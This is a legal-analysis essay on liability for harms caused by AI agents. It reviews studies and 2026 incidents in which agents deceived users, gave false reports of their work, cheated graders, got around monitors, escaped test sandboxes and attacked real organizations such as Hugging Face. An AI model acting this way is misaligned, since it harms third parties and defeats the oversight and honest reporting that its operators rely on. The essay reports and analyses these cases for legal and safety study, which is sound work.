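Ramakrishnan rejects Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover AI behaviour that nobody knows how to prevent, because releasing a model despite that danger can itself be careless. He cites a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that flew out of a ground and hit a woman, in which Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket where doing so creates a substantial risk. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court similarly held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

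He found no lawsuit in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. He expects a jury to react badly to a company that says it knew its model might do something terrible and could not stop it.

If courts regularly examine the decision to release a model, a negligence rule can avoid the wrong result in the invented example, because releasing a model that does 12 units of harm for 11 units of benefit would be careless. Weil's objection would still apply if judges left such decisions to companies, as they leave drivers to choose their own routes.

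Weil has also argued that victims will struggle to prove causation. If a developer skipped some tests, the victim has to show that the tests would have prevented the injury, and nobody may be able to trace how the model came to act as it did. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. If a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, courts may presume that the victim would have followed a warning. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act was careless because it made a certain type of accident more likely, and an accident of that type then happened, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

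Under strict liability, a developer could also reduce its liability by choosing a riskier form of release, because victims must still prove causation. Victims of a cyberattack may find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if the developer published the model for anyone to download than if it kept the model on its own computers and recorded what users did. Under negligence, a court could count the decision to publish against the developer.

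### The agent as an employee

Some scholars, including Lior and Huberman, compare an AI agent to an employee instead of a weapon. If the law did the same, users or developers would be vicariously liable, as employers are, whenever an agent did something that would be a tort if a human did it, no matter how careful they had been themselves.

This describes Case B well in one respect. A human debt collector who lied to a debtor's employer to get the money would still be doing the job, though badly, so the debtor could recover from the collection agency without proving that the agency was careless. Ramakrishnan accepts that the model works fairly well when an agent does something like an intentional tort, because an agent that pursues a goal has an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

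His objections are these:

- If an agent buying supplies for a party wandered off and defrauded a stranger, the fraud would fall outside its job, and the victim might have no claim.
- A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has no continuing control over it. The model then works for whoever runs it, much as a young man trained by a charity no longer acts for the charity when he takes a job elsewhere.
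- It is often unclear what a "careless" agent would be. A court could compare a medical model's error rate with that of doctors, but if nearly all doctors use the same model, the comparison is circular. For jobs that no human does, there may be nothing to compare it with.
- The model can behave reasonably while the developer does not. Suppose an agent tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe because the developer gave it an unreliable database. The agent may have had no reason to distrust the database, but the developer should still answer for supplying it.
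- Developers might choose worse safeguards. Training a model to refuse suspicious requests would protect a developer from claims about the model's conduct, while checking users' identities might prevent more harm without giving the developer the same protection.

These are mainly objections to vicarious liability for developers, and to using it without ordinary negligence. They are weaker against the idea that a business should pay when its own agent lies to collect its debts, because the business controls the agent's task and the lie is closely connected to that task. But an individual user may be unable to pay.

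### A rule for agents that act like wrongdoers

Ramakrishnan identifies one advantage of vicarious liability. Under negligence law, the victim of an agent's fraud may get nothing even from a careless developer, because the loss is purely economic. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole".

He illustrates the problem with a well-known stock trader whose parrot escapes and talks about the markets. A passer-by who invests on the parrot's advice and loses money cannot sue the trader. Ordinary negligence law treats the developer of a fraudulent agent like the trader, even though the developer built the agent and could have tested it for dishonesty.

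He proposes two changes. The first is a new duty that would require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. He supports this partly by noting that leading companies have already promised governments to guard against such behaviour. He also cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let the victim of an employee's fraud sue an investment bank for careless supervision, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. An AI developer is more closely connected to the wrong than the bank was, because it made the agent.

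The second change, Ramakrishnan's *behavioral malfunction doctrine*, would let a victim who shows that an agent did something clearly wrong take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could combine. One covers serious and injurious acts that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. The other covers behaviour that violates users' or other people's clear expectations of safety.

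This resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that normally happens only when someone is careless. The developer can still present evidence of its precautions, which the jury may accept. In a stricter version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

The rule would help victims who cannot find an expert witness. Frontier AI companies employ many of the relevant experts, and many outside specialists used to work for them or depend on them for access to models. The rule would also protect developers from the claims that made Ramakrishnan worry about strict liability, because a model that teaches programming well has not malfunctioned if a student later uses those skills to steal.

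How strongly a malfunction suggests carelessness depends on how often careful developers' agents malfunction in the same way. Suppose careless developers' agents make a false accusation in one of 200 jobs, and careful developers' agents in one of 100,000. A false accusation is then 500 times as likely from a careless developer's agent, so it is strong evidence of carelessness. If careful developers can only get the rate down to one in 250, the accusation is almost no evidence of whether the developer tested properly. The main question would then be whether anyone should have released such an agent for debt collection, and a jury would need evidence about that.

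### Misuse by a person and harm the agent chose

In Case A, the rules for guns are the better starting point. The user ordered the harassment and should pay damages for it. The developer should also pay if it was careless, for example by leaving out a cheap safeguard against obvious threats, but not merely because its agent was useful to a bully. Strict liability would give developers reason to restrict many harmless uses to prevent a few harmful ones.

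An agent differs from a gun because a developer can train it to refuse an order. A human debt collector who threatened a debtor on a client's orders would be a wrongdoer along with the client, so Ramakrishnan's first definition could cover an agent that obeyed the same orders. The debtor could then sue the user and also take a claim against the developer to a jury. That seems fair if the order was plainly to threaten someone, but it would be much less fair if the user had tricked the agent by inventing an innocent purpose.

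In Case B, no person chose the harm, and the malfunction rule best suits the claim against the developer. The rule applies because of what the agent did, so the debtor needn't show that AI development in general is as dangerous as blasting. If the agent burst the debtor's pipes, the developer would already have a duty of care, and the rule would help the debtor prove a breach. For a claim over the false letter, a court would also have to recognize a duty to protect reputations, which Ramakrishnan notes some courts have considered.

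The explosives rule makes most sense for agents that could do great physical damage even when built and used carefully, and that bring outsiders little benefit. An agent that writes to a debtor's employer is not in that group. The drawback of relying on negligence in Case B is that a careful developer can win, leaving the debtor to recover from the user or go without compensation.

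## Experiments on how agents behave and on whom people blame

Tests of AI agents can help the debtor in Case B prove foreseeability, because a developer that has watched its agent break rules to finish a task can't easily say that nobody expected it. As early as June 2025, Anthropic published a study by Lynch and colleagues on such behaviour, which it called *agentic misalignment*, and researchers have since tested more capable agents. Psychologists and economists have studied whom people blame when a machine does harm, and what people will let a machine do for them.

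### Reaching the goal by another route

The agent in Case B was supposed to collect a debt and found its own way to do it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do something similar in computer security. Each of its 898 tasks involved a known flaw in real software, such as the Linux operating system or the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript. The agent had to use the flaw to run code it had no right to run, and prove it had done so by retrieving a secret value, called a flag, from a sealed-off test machine.

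Retrieving the flag did not count as success by itself. Another AI system read the record of each attempt and judged whether the agent had used the assigned flaw or a different one.

| Model | Flags retrieved | Through the assigned flaw | By another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
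| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Across the seven models, agents reached the goal by another route in 206 of 575 cases, or 36%. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw close to the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, it concluded that the assigned flaw would not lead to the goal and looked for entirely new ones.

The judging seems reliable. The researchers compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 attempts. The first judge agreed with the experts on all 58, and the second on 56. In both of its mistakes, the second judge credited the agent with using the assigned flaw when it had used another. Only the second judge assessed Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, so the table may slightly understate how often those models used a different flaw.

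These results are good evidence that a developer can expect its agents to depart from the suggested means, but not that it can expect them to do harm. The researchers had asked the agents to break into the test machines, and breaking in by a different route hurt nobody. In Case B, the user asked for something lawful, and the means the agent chose was itself the wrongful act. The experiment supports only the first half of what the debtor has to prove, which is that an agent given a goal and left free to choose how to pursue it will often do something its user did not have in mind.

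*ExploitGym* also contains evidence about control. The main experiments ran with the companies' safety filters switched off, under programmes for approved security researchers. When the researchers switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an attack on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. But these requests were easy to filter because they were explicitly for an attack, much as the order in Case A is explicitly for harassment. The request in Case B is an ordinary instruction to collect some debts, so a filter that checked only the request would probably let it through.

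### What four companies showed METR

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, examines agents that AI companies use for their own work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and described how they used and monitored agents. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an account of the report in Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter, Anthropic told METR that AI wrote a large percentage of its code, and Google said that almost all its coding work involved AI assistance. The agents often had permissions like those of human employees, and METR knew of no company with strict rules on human oversight of what they did.

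METR collected cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 of them:

- 18 come from METR's own tests of the models that the companies shared;
- 24 come from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and METR believes that most of these happened in real use;
- 2 come from companies that asked to remain anonymous.

In 25 of the cases, the agent went beyond its task and acted deceptively. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that it had finished the work. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened the margin of error in its own estimate so the result would not look suspiciously exact. METR judged that in five cases the deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely. But no agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the logs, so routine monitoring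 could have caught all 44 cases.

These cases are more useful to the debtor than the results from *ExploitGym*, because the agents did things that their users would have forbidden. METR also left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to have finished them. The agent in Case B behaves in roughly this way. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

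The number 44 is a poor measure of frequency. METR found more than 100 successful attempts at cheating in its own tests and listed only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Which other cases it could list depended on what companies chose to publish, and METR says it cannot rule out much worse ones that nobody reported or noticed. The companies could also withdraw from the project without anyone knowing, and could have non-public details removed. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor important to its conclusions.

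Secure AI Now reports a figure that is closer to a rate: 16% of the successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. A developer who knew this could hardly call cheating a surprise, but the figure covers long technical tasks that strain an agent's abilities. Collecting a small debt might be much easier, or hard in a different way, since a debtor who has no money cannot pay however good the agent is.

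METR found that companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour. However, a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving agent disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, and METR thinks that current models would find it very hard to do the same. At the time of the report, then, a developer that did not monitor its agents was giving up a good chance of discovering misbehaviour.

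Similar incidents occurred outside METR's cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers, and METR then called for independent investigations of serious incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later found unauthorized online actions by agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

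### Asking permission after acting

The obvious precaution in Case B is to have the agent ask its user before it contacts third parties. *The Agent Knew* (October 2026) suggests that how the developer builds this in matters a great deal. It tested four models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and gpt-oss-20b. In each task, the agent read a fact that made a certain action off limits. Some agents took the action anyway, and the researchers compared those agents' reports with what the agents had done.

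The researchers examined 1,081 violations by agents that had already read the decisive fact. When an agent asked for permission after it had acted, as though the action were still to come, it went on to give a false report 70% of the time, compared with 8% when it made no such request. Forgetting does not explain much of this. When the researchers showed the agent an accurate log of its actions just before it wrote its report, the rate of these false reports fell only from 80% to 71%. The study also tested the leading companies' agents on a benchmark of customer service tasks and found that they tended to invent the authorization *before* acting.

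If the developer in Case B only instructs the agent to ask first, the agent might email the employer anyway, request permission afterwards and tell the user that it is waiting for an answer. The precaution is much stronger if the email software blocks messages to new addresses until the user clicks a button. This control is closer to a safety catch because it does not depend on the agent following instructions.

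False reports also make it harder to rely on the user as a check. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a user often cannot tell from an agent's final answer what work it did, so the study gives coding agents files to review and compares their account of the review with a record of their actions. A user who reads "contacted the debtor and followed up" does not learn about a letter to the employer. This strengthens both a careful user's defence and the argument that the developer, who can keep full records, should be the one to examine them.

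### Are these experiments over-interpreted?

Researchers describe many of these results with words such as "deception", which normally refer to a person's state of mind. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that such research often claims more than its evidence supports. A model may produce a false statement because it is playing a role, has misunderstood its instructions or has learned a habit of finishing tasks whatever the consequences. Counting false statements does not distinguish between these explanations.

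In one study, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, apparently to preserve themselves. Other researchers investigated and found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and from incentives to complete the task.

The measurements can also be unreliable. Researchers usually have an AI system grade thousands of answers, and the results depend on which grader they choose. Gupta and colleagues graded one set of answers in several defensible ways, and the share judged harmful ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The answers came from models that earlier training had supposedly made harmful. They also checked a well-known set of deception tests and found that 18% of the scenarios lacked the information needed to tell whether an answer was deceptive, although the tests' makers had reported that human reviewers agreed with 97.1% of the grades.

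Other researchers have also had trouble measuring how agents behave. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) measured agentic misalignment by how often models committed murder or smuggled out data in simulated scenarios. An earlier grader had reported about twice as many murders as it should have. In one comparison, a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two versions of a model shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers measured both in the same session.

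*Emergence World* (2026), a long simulation in which many agents live together, used a grader that could mark true accusations as lies, such as one agent's report of a theft that had really happened. But the researchers confirmed a number of frauds over resources by comparing the agents' statements with the simulation's own accounts. Agents running on Claude committed 18 of these frauds.

Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers say which of three kinds of evidence they have. *Behavioural* evidence shows how often a model does something in a particular setting, as judged by a particular grader. *Functional* evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has harmful effects in realistic use. *Causal* evidence shows why the model does it, which requires experiments that change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations. They think many papers have only behavioural evidence but use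 language that implies a cause, such as an intention to deceive.

The criticism is scientifically sound, but it weakens the debtor's lawsuit less than one might expect. Harm can be foreseeable whatever the agent's motives, just as a keeper can foresee that a dog will bite without knowing why. Behavioural evidence is often enough to put a developer on notice, and Gupta and colleagues themselves say it can justify monitoring, further investigation and public disclosure.

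The cause of an agent's behaviour matters more when a court asks what the developer should have done. If an agent lies because its instructions are ambiguous, writing clearer ones might take very little effort, and it would be careless not to. If it lies because of how the developer trained the model, removing the habit could take months. The same behavioural result could therefore lead to different verdicts, depending on its cause.

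### How much a test can tell a developer

A contrived test can show that a kind of behaviour is possible. If the developer ran the test or read about it, the test can also show that the developer knew the behaviour was possible. It can't show how often the behaviour occurs in use, because its designers chose the setting to bring the behaviour out.

A developer can estimate the real rate more accurately by running its agent on many ordinary tasks. Suppose, as before, that the agent makes a false accusation in one of every 200 debt collection jobs and sends a false letter to an employer in one of every 5,000. If the jobs are independent and an event has probability *p* in each, the chance that it never occurs in *n* test jobs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

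| Test jobs | Chance of seeing no false accusation | Chance of seeing no false letter to an employer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 98% |
| 300 | 22% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 82% |

By the table's figures, a developer that ran 1,000 realistic test jobs would almost certainly see a false accusation but probably not a letter to an employer. If a court describes the harm broadly, as false accusations, it is reasonable to expect the developer to know about it, since moderate testing would reveal it. If the court instead requires knowledge of letters to employers, a developer could test conscientiously, never see one, and win the case.

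The calculation assumes that the test jobs resemble real ones. Tests with invented debtors who always answer politely would reveal little about how an agent treats angry or silent ones. The calculation also assumes that somebody checks what the agent did in each job, since the agent's own report may leave out the accusation.

Few individual users will have seen such tests, but published ones weaken the defence of a business that deploys thousands of agents, because it has the resources to read them and run its own.

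### Whom people blame

Judges and philosophers have reasons for treating a machine as an instrument or as something more, but juries also decide many cases, and jurors bring their own intuitions. Experiments suggest that people see a machine either way, depending on how a scenario describes it.

For *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz ran three surveys about a military dilemma. Each participant read about a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone that had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound, at the risk of killing a child, or to cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack.

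Seventy-two percent of participants were comfortable judging the AI system morally, but only 51% were comfortable judging the drone that way. The two machines faced the same decision, so the description alone seems to have made a difference. A drone sounds like a weapon, and about half the participants may have seen it only as one.

Those who were willing to judge applied the same standard to all three, and more than 80% said that the missile should be launched. However, their pattern of blame differed between the pilot and the machines. The researchers suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, so orders and approval from above can justify what the pilot does, and that people apply this justification less readily to a machine. If so, people may think a machine decides more independently than a soldier does, although it follows its instructions at least as closely.

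Elizabeth Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan varied the robot's autonomy in *Attributing Blame to Robots* (2021). Participants read about teams of humans and robots that failed at a task, then divided the blame among the human, the robot and the circumstances. They blamed a robot described as autonomous almost as much as the human, but blamed one described as not autonomous almost as little as the circumstances.

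This experiment comes close to directly testing whether people stop seeing a machine as a weapon when it is autonomous, and it found that they largely do. However, participants had to choose between blaming the human teammate, the robot and the circumstances, so someone who wanted to blame the robot's manufacturer might have blamed the robot instead. In a lawsuit over Case B, the jury could blame the developer directly.

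In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants whom they blamed when a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient with the makers of faulty systems.

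This suggests that the developer in Case B would benefit from emphasizing the user's decision to go to bed. A jury that sees the lack of supervision as a second mistake may shift blame from the agent and its developer to the user. But a person who shares control of a car is supposed to watch the road, whereas this developer sells the agent so that nobody has to watch it.

People can blame a machine without believing that punishing it would achieve anything. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) found that participants wanted to punish automated agents that did harm, even though they did not attribute mental states to the agents. Yet participants did not think that such punishment would deter anyone or give wrongdoers what they deserved, and they were unwilling to let machines own assets that could be used to pay a fine.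 This gives some support to the idea of a retribution gap, since even people who see that there is no suitable target for punishment still want to punish.

All these studies asked people to react to short written stories, mostly about robots, cars and drones. Real jurors hear evidence for days and receive instructions on the law, so the results are better evidence of jurors' initial assumptions than of their verdicts.

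### Wanting a harm without ordering it

Cases A and B leave out a user who would be glad to see the debtor harassed but would rather not say so. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied something similar in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

In the basic task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and higher reports earned them more money. They could cheat, for example by reporting a six when they had rolled a two. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report for them. In one version, participants instructed the machine by writing explicit rules about what to report for each roll. In another, they only set a goal, by choosing a point on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

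About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave the machine explicit rules and between 12% and 16% when they only had to set a goal. A person who moves a slider towards profit can leave the lie to the machine instead of spelling it out in a rule such as "if the roll is two, report six".

The researchers also had people give written instructions to human agents and to language models. When the instructions were plainly dishonest, the models usually complied, much more often than the human agents did. Warnings built into the models helped only partly. The most effective safeguard was to explicitly forbid the particular kind of cheating in the task instructions, but such a rule is hard to write in advance for an agent that does thousands of different jobs.

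The stakes in the die task were small, and cheating took money only from whoever funded the experiment. People might be more reluctant to have a machine harm a named person. The slider's vagueness was also unusually easy to see through, since anyone who chose maximum profit over accuracy could guess what would happen. Still, the difference between 95% and 16% is too large to dismiss, and it came from changing how people gave the instruction while what they stood to gain stayed the same.

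This matters for the analogy with weapons because a person using a gun cannot be vague. Someone who wants an enemy hurt has to point the gun and pull the trigger, or find another person to do it, who may refuse. If an agent accepts the instruction "get the money, I don't need to know how", the user needs neither to act directly nor to find a willing person. The user then has less control over the details but may contribute to the harm just as deliberately as in Case A.

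Under the criminal law doctrine of *wilful blindness*, American courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A user who only wrote a careless instruction would not meet that test, but one who had seen the agent lie for money and then turned off its reports before assigning it the next debtor might.

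## Incidents in which AI agents attacked real targets

AI agents have broken into real organizations' computers, sometimes on people's orders and sometimes without them. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state chose their victims and used Anthropic's agent to attack them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked organizations that nobody at either company had chosen. These are the real incidents closest to Case B, in which the agent picks the victim.

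### When people choose the victim

Anthropic disclosed the Chinese campaign in November 2025. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, the hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology firms and government agencies. The hackers picked the targets and left most of the work to Claude. They also lied to Claude, saying it worked for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences.

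This is Case A on a larger scale. Claude chose many of the steps, but the hackers had already decided whom to attack, and they are as responsible as if they had typed every command themselves. The lie matters more for Anthropic's share of the responsibility than for theirs. The hackers had to deceive Claude, which nobody has to do to fire a gun, and this suggests that Anthropic had made Claude at least somewhat hard to misuse.

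Several American states are suing OpenAI over harm done by people whom ChatGPT, at most, advised. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The complaints allege, among other things, that the chatbot assisted violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built age-appropriate protections and wants to work with the states.

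Like gun makers, OpenAI can argue that the attacker chose to attack. But ChatGPT, unlike a gun, talks with its user, so this defence would be weaker if the states proved that ChatGPT had given the attacker a motive by encouraging an attack than if it had only answered questions.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a security benchmark in which agents break into test machines. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so it could measure its models' full ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and told them to use only the flaw specified in their task.

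Some of the tasks were impossible, because not every flaw lets an attacker in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack, 93% came from those 198.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

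Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR's investigators examined the agents' written reasoning and found that many had already worked out the secret value they had to submit, but expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained it. These agents hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the grader worked. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test.

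METR classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. It found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so OpenAI's first explanation was more incomplete than wrong. OpenAI's grader never checked how an agent had obtained the value, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote that the user had authorized only the test server, and another refused to take part. The agents dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after one objected that this would be social engineering. But of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it. METR found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

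The two companies describe the losses differently. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials. In a later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it said that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. OpenAI's technical report also lists four private code repositories and credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. The accounts are compatible because the code and credentials belonged to Hugging Face, not its customers.

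The agents do not seem to have set out to destroy anything. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an employee who noticed that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems was only a simulation.

Reports disagree about how long the attack lasted. Cohen and colleagues say under two days, and The Decoder says two and a half. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, from July 9 to July 13, but it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' services. OpenAI dates the break-in at Hugging Face itself to July 11–13.

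OpenAI's technical report and the accounts from Hugging Face and METR show when each company learned what:

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | A team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | | A security alert leads to an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and shut it down |
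| July 7 | | Security tests resume |
| July 13 | Locks the agents out | |
| July 16 | Discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it | |
| July 17 | | Asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | | Receives an alert about agents in its own systems |
| July 20 | Learns of OpenAI's involvement | Connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | | Discloses its involvement |

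OpenAI's first disclosure said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the alert on July 19. But Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its own systems on July 13, and on July 17 OpenAI was still making enquiries as a worried customer.

The agents also used accounts on four other services, relaying traffic through one, storing data in another and only reading from the other two. They took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base for the attack, but did not break into Modal's own platform.

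OpenAI built the models, ran them and set their task, so there is no need to divide responsibility between a developer, a deployer and a user. The incident also differs from Case B in that OpenAI had ordered the agents to break into something. This makes it a little like a bullet leaving a firing range, except that the agents looked for a target that might help them.

### Anthropic's simulated exercises

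OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organizations. In each test, Claude was told to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target, and that it was in a simulation without internet access. It did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that hosted the tests.

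In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated company, so it attacked the real one, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but this did not make it stop. In two runs, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

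Claude Mythos 5 harmed a company it was not targeting. It published a malicious software package on a public registry, hoping that its intended target, a fictional company, would install it. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security firm that routinely scans such packages, and Claude used the firm's credentials to get further into the firm's systems. Claude had noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then reasoned that it was still in a simulation.

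In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Mythos 5's victim was like someone near a bomb, because the software affected whoever installed it. The other two incidents are more like a film shoot where a props assistant hands an actor a loaded gun and says it is empty. If the actor fires as the script requires, most of the blame lies with whoever should have checked the gun.

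Anthropic similarly considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This is convincing for the research model, which stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after realizing that the target was real. Anthropic also admits that Mythos 5 went further than was ideal, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

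### Incidents that companies did not report

Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered another episode before OpenAI had disclosed it to the public. They found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the lack of disclosure in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A few days later, Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reported further findings.

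According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI explained that it had classified the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because the attack affected the security of OpenAI and others. It had classified the wiki episode as an example of misalignment, similar to behaviour it had already described. This distinction is reasonable for deciding how quickly to react, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to tell the public, because the company whose agents misbehaved also chooses the label.

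OpenAI promised a new framework for reporting such events. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that existing American transparency laws would not cover these events.

Nobody knows how many similar attacks have happened. Anthropic looked for its incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one, and the two victims it reached had not noticed the attacks. Other incidents came from outside testers. OpenAI says one involved the UK AI Security Institute, which had given the agents internet access so that they would work more like real attackers.

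The known incidents are also a poor guide to how often agents attack someone. Anthropic found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 runs it reviewed, while over 90% of those 533 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The conditions were very different, because most of Anthropic's agents may never have had a reason to look beyond the test, whereas many of OpenAI's had impossible tasks and hundreds of other agents urging them on. Both companies ran their tests without the safeguards that protect released products, and both say those safeguards would have caught or blocked the behaviour. METR thought OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

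METR's investigation is the most independent evidence available, though OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR's team had only six days on site and more than a thousand very long records to read, so it gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it.

These weaknesses matter more for estimating risk than for deciding whether an attack was foreseeable. Even one well-documented attack shows that agents given a security task may attack outsiders. Since July 2026, no developer running such a test could credibly say that it had no reason to expect this.

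### Rogue agents or a dangerous test

Newspapers said OpenAI's agents had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in an interview for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In his view, OpenAI asked the agents to do something and they did it by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, accepted the word in a limited sense, because the agents went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but he did not think they had developed malicious goals.

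If Woodward is right, OpenAI could have kept control by running the test differently. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that such tests are normal but that OpenAI should probably have cut this one off from the outside world completely. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company did not by default monitor the system it used to test its models.

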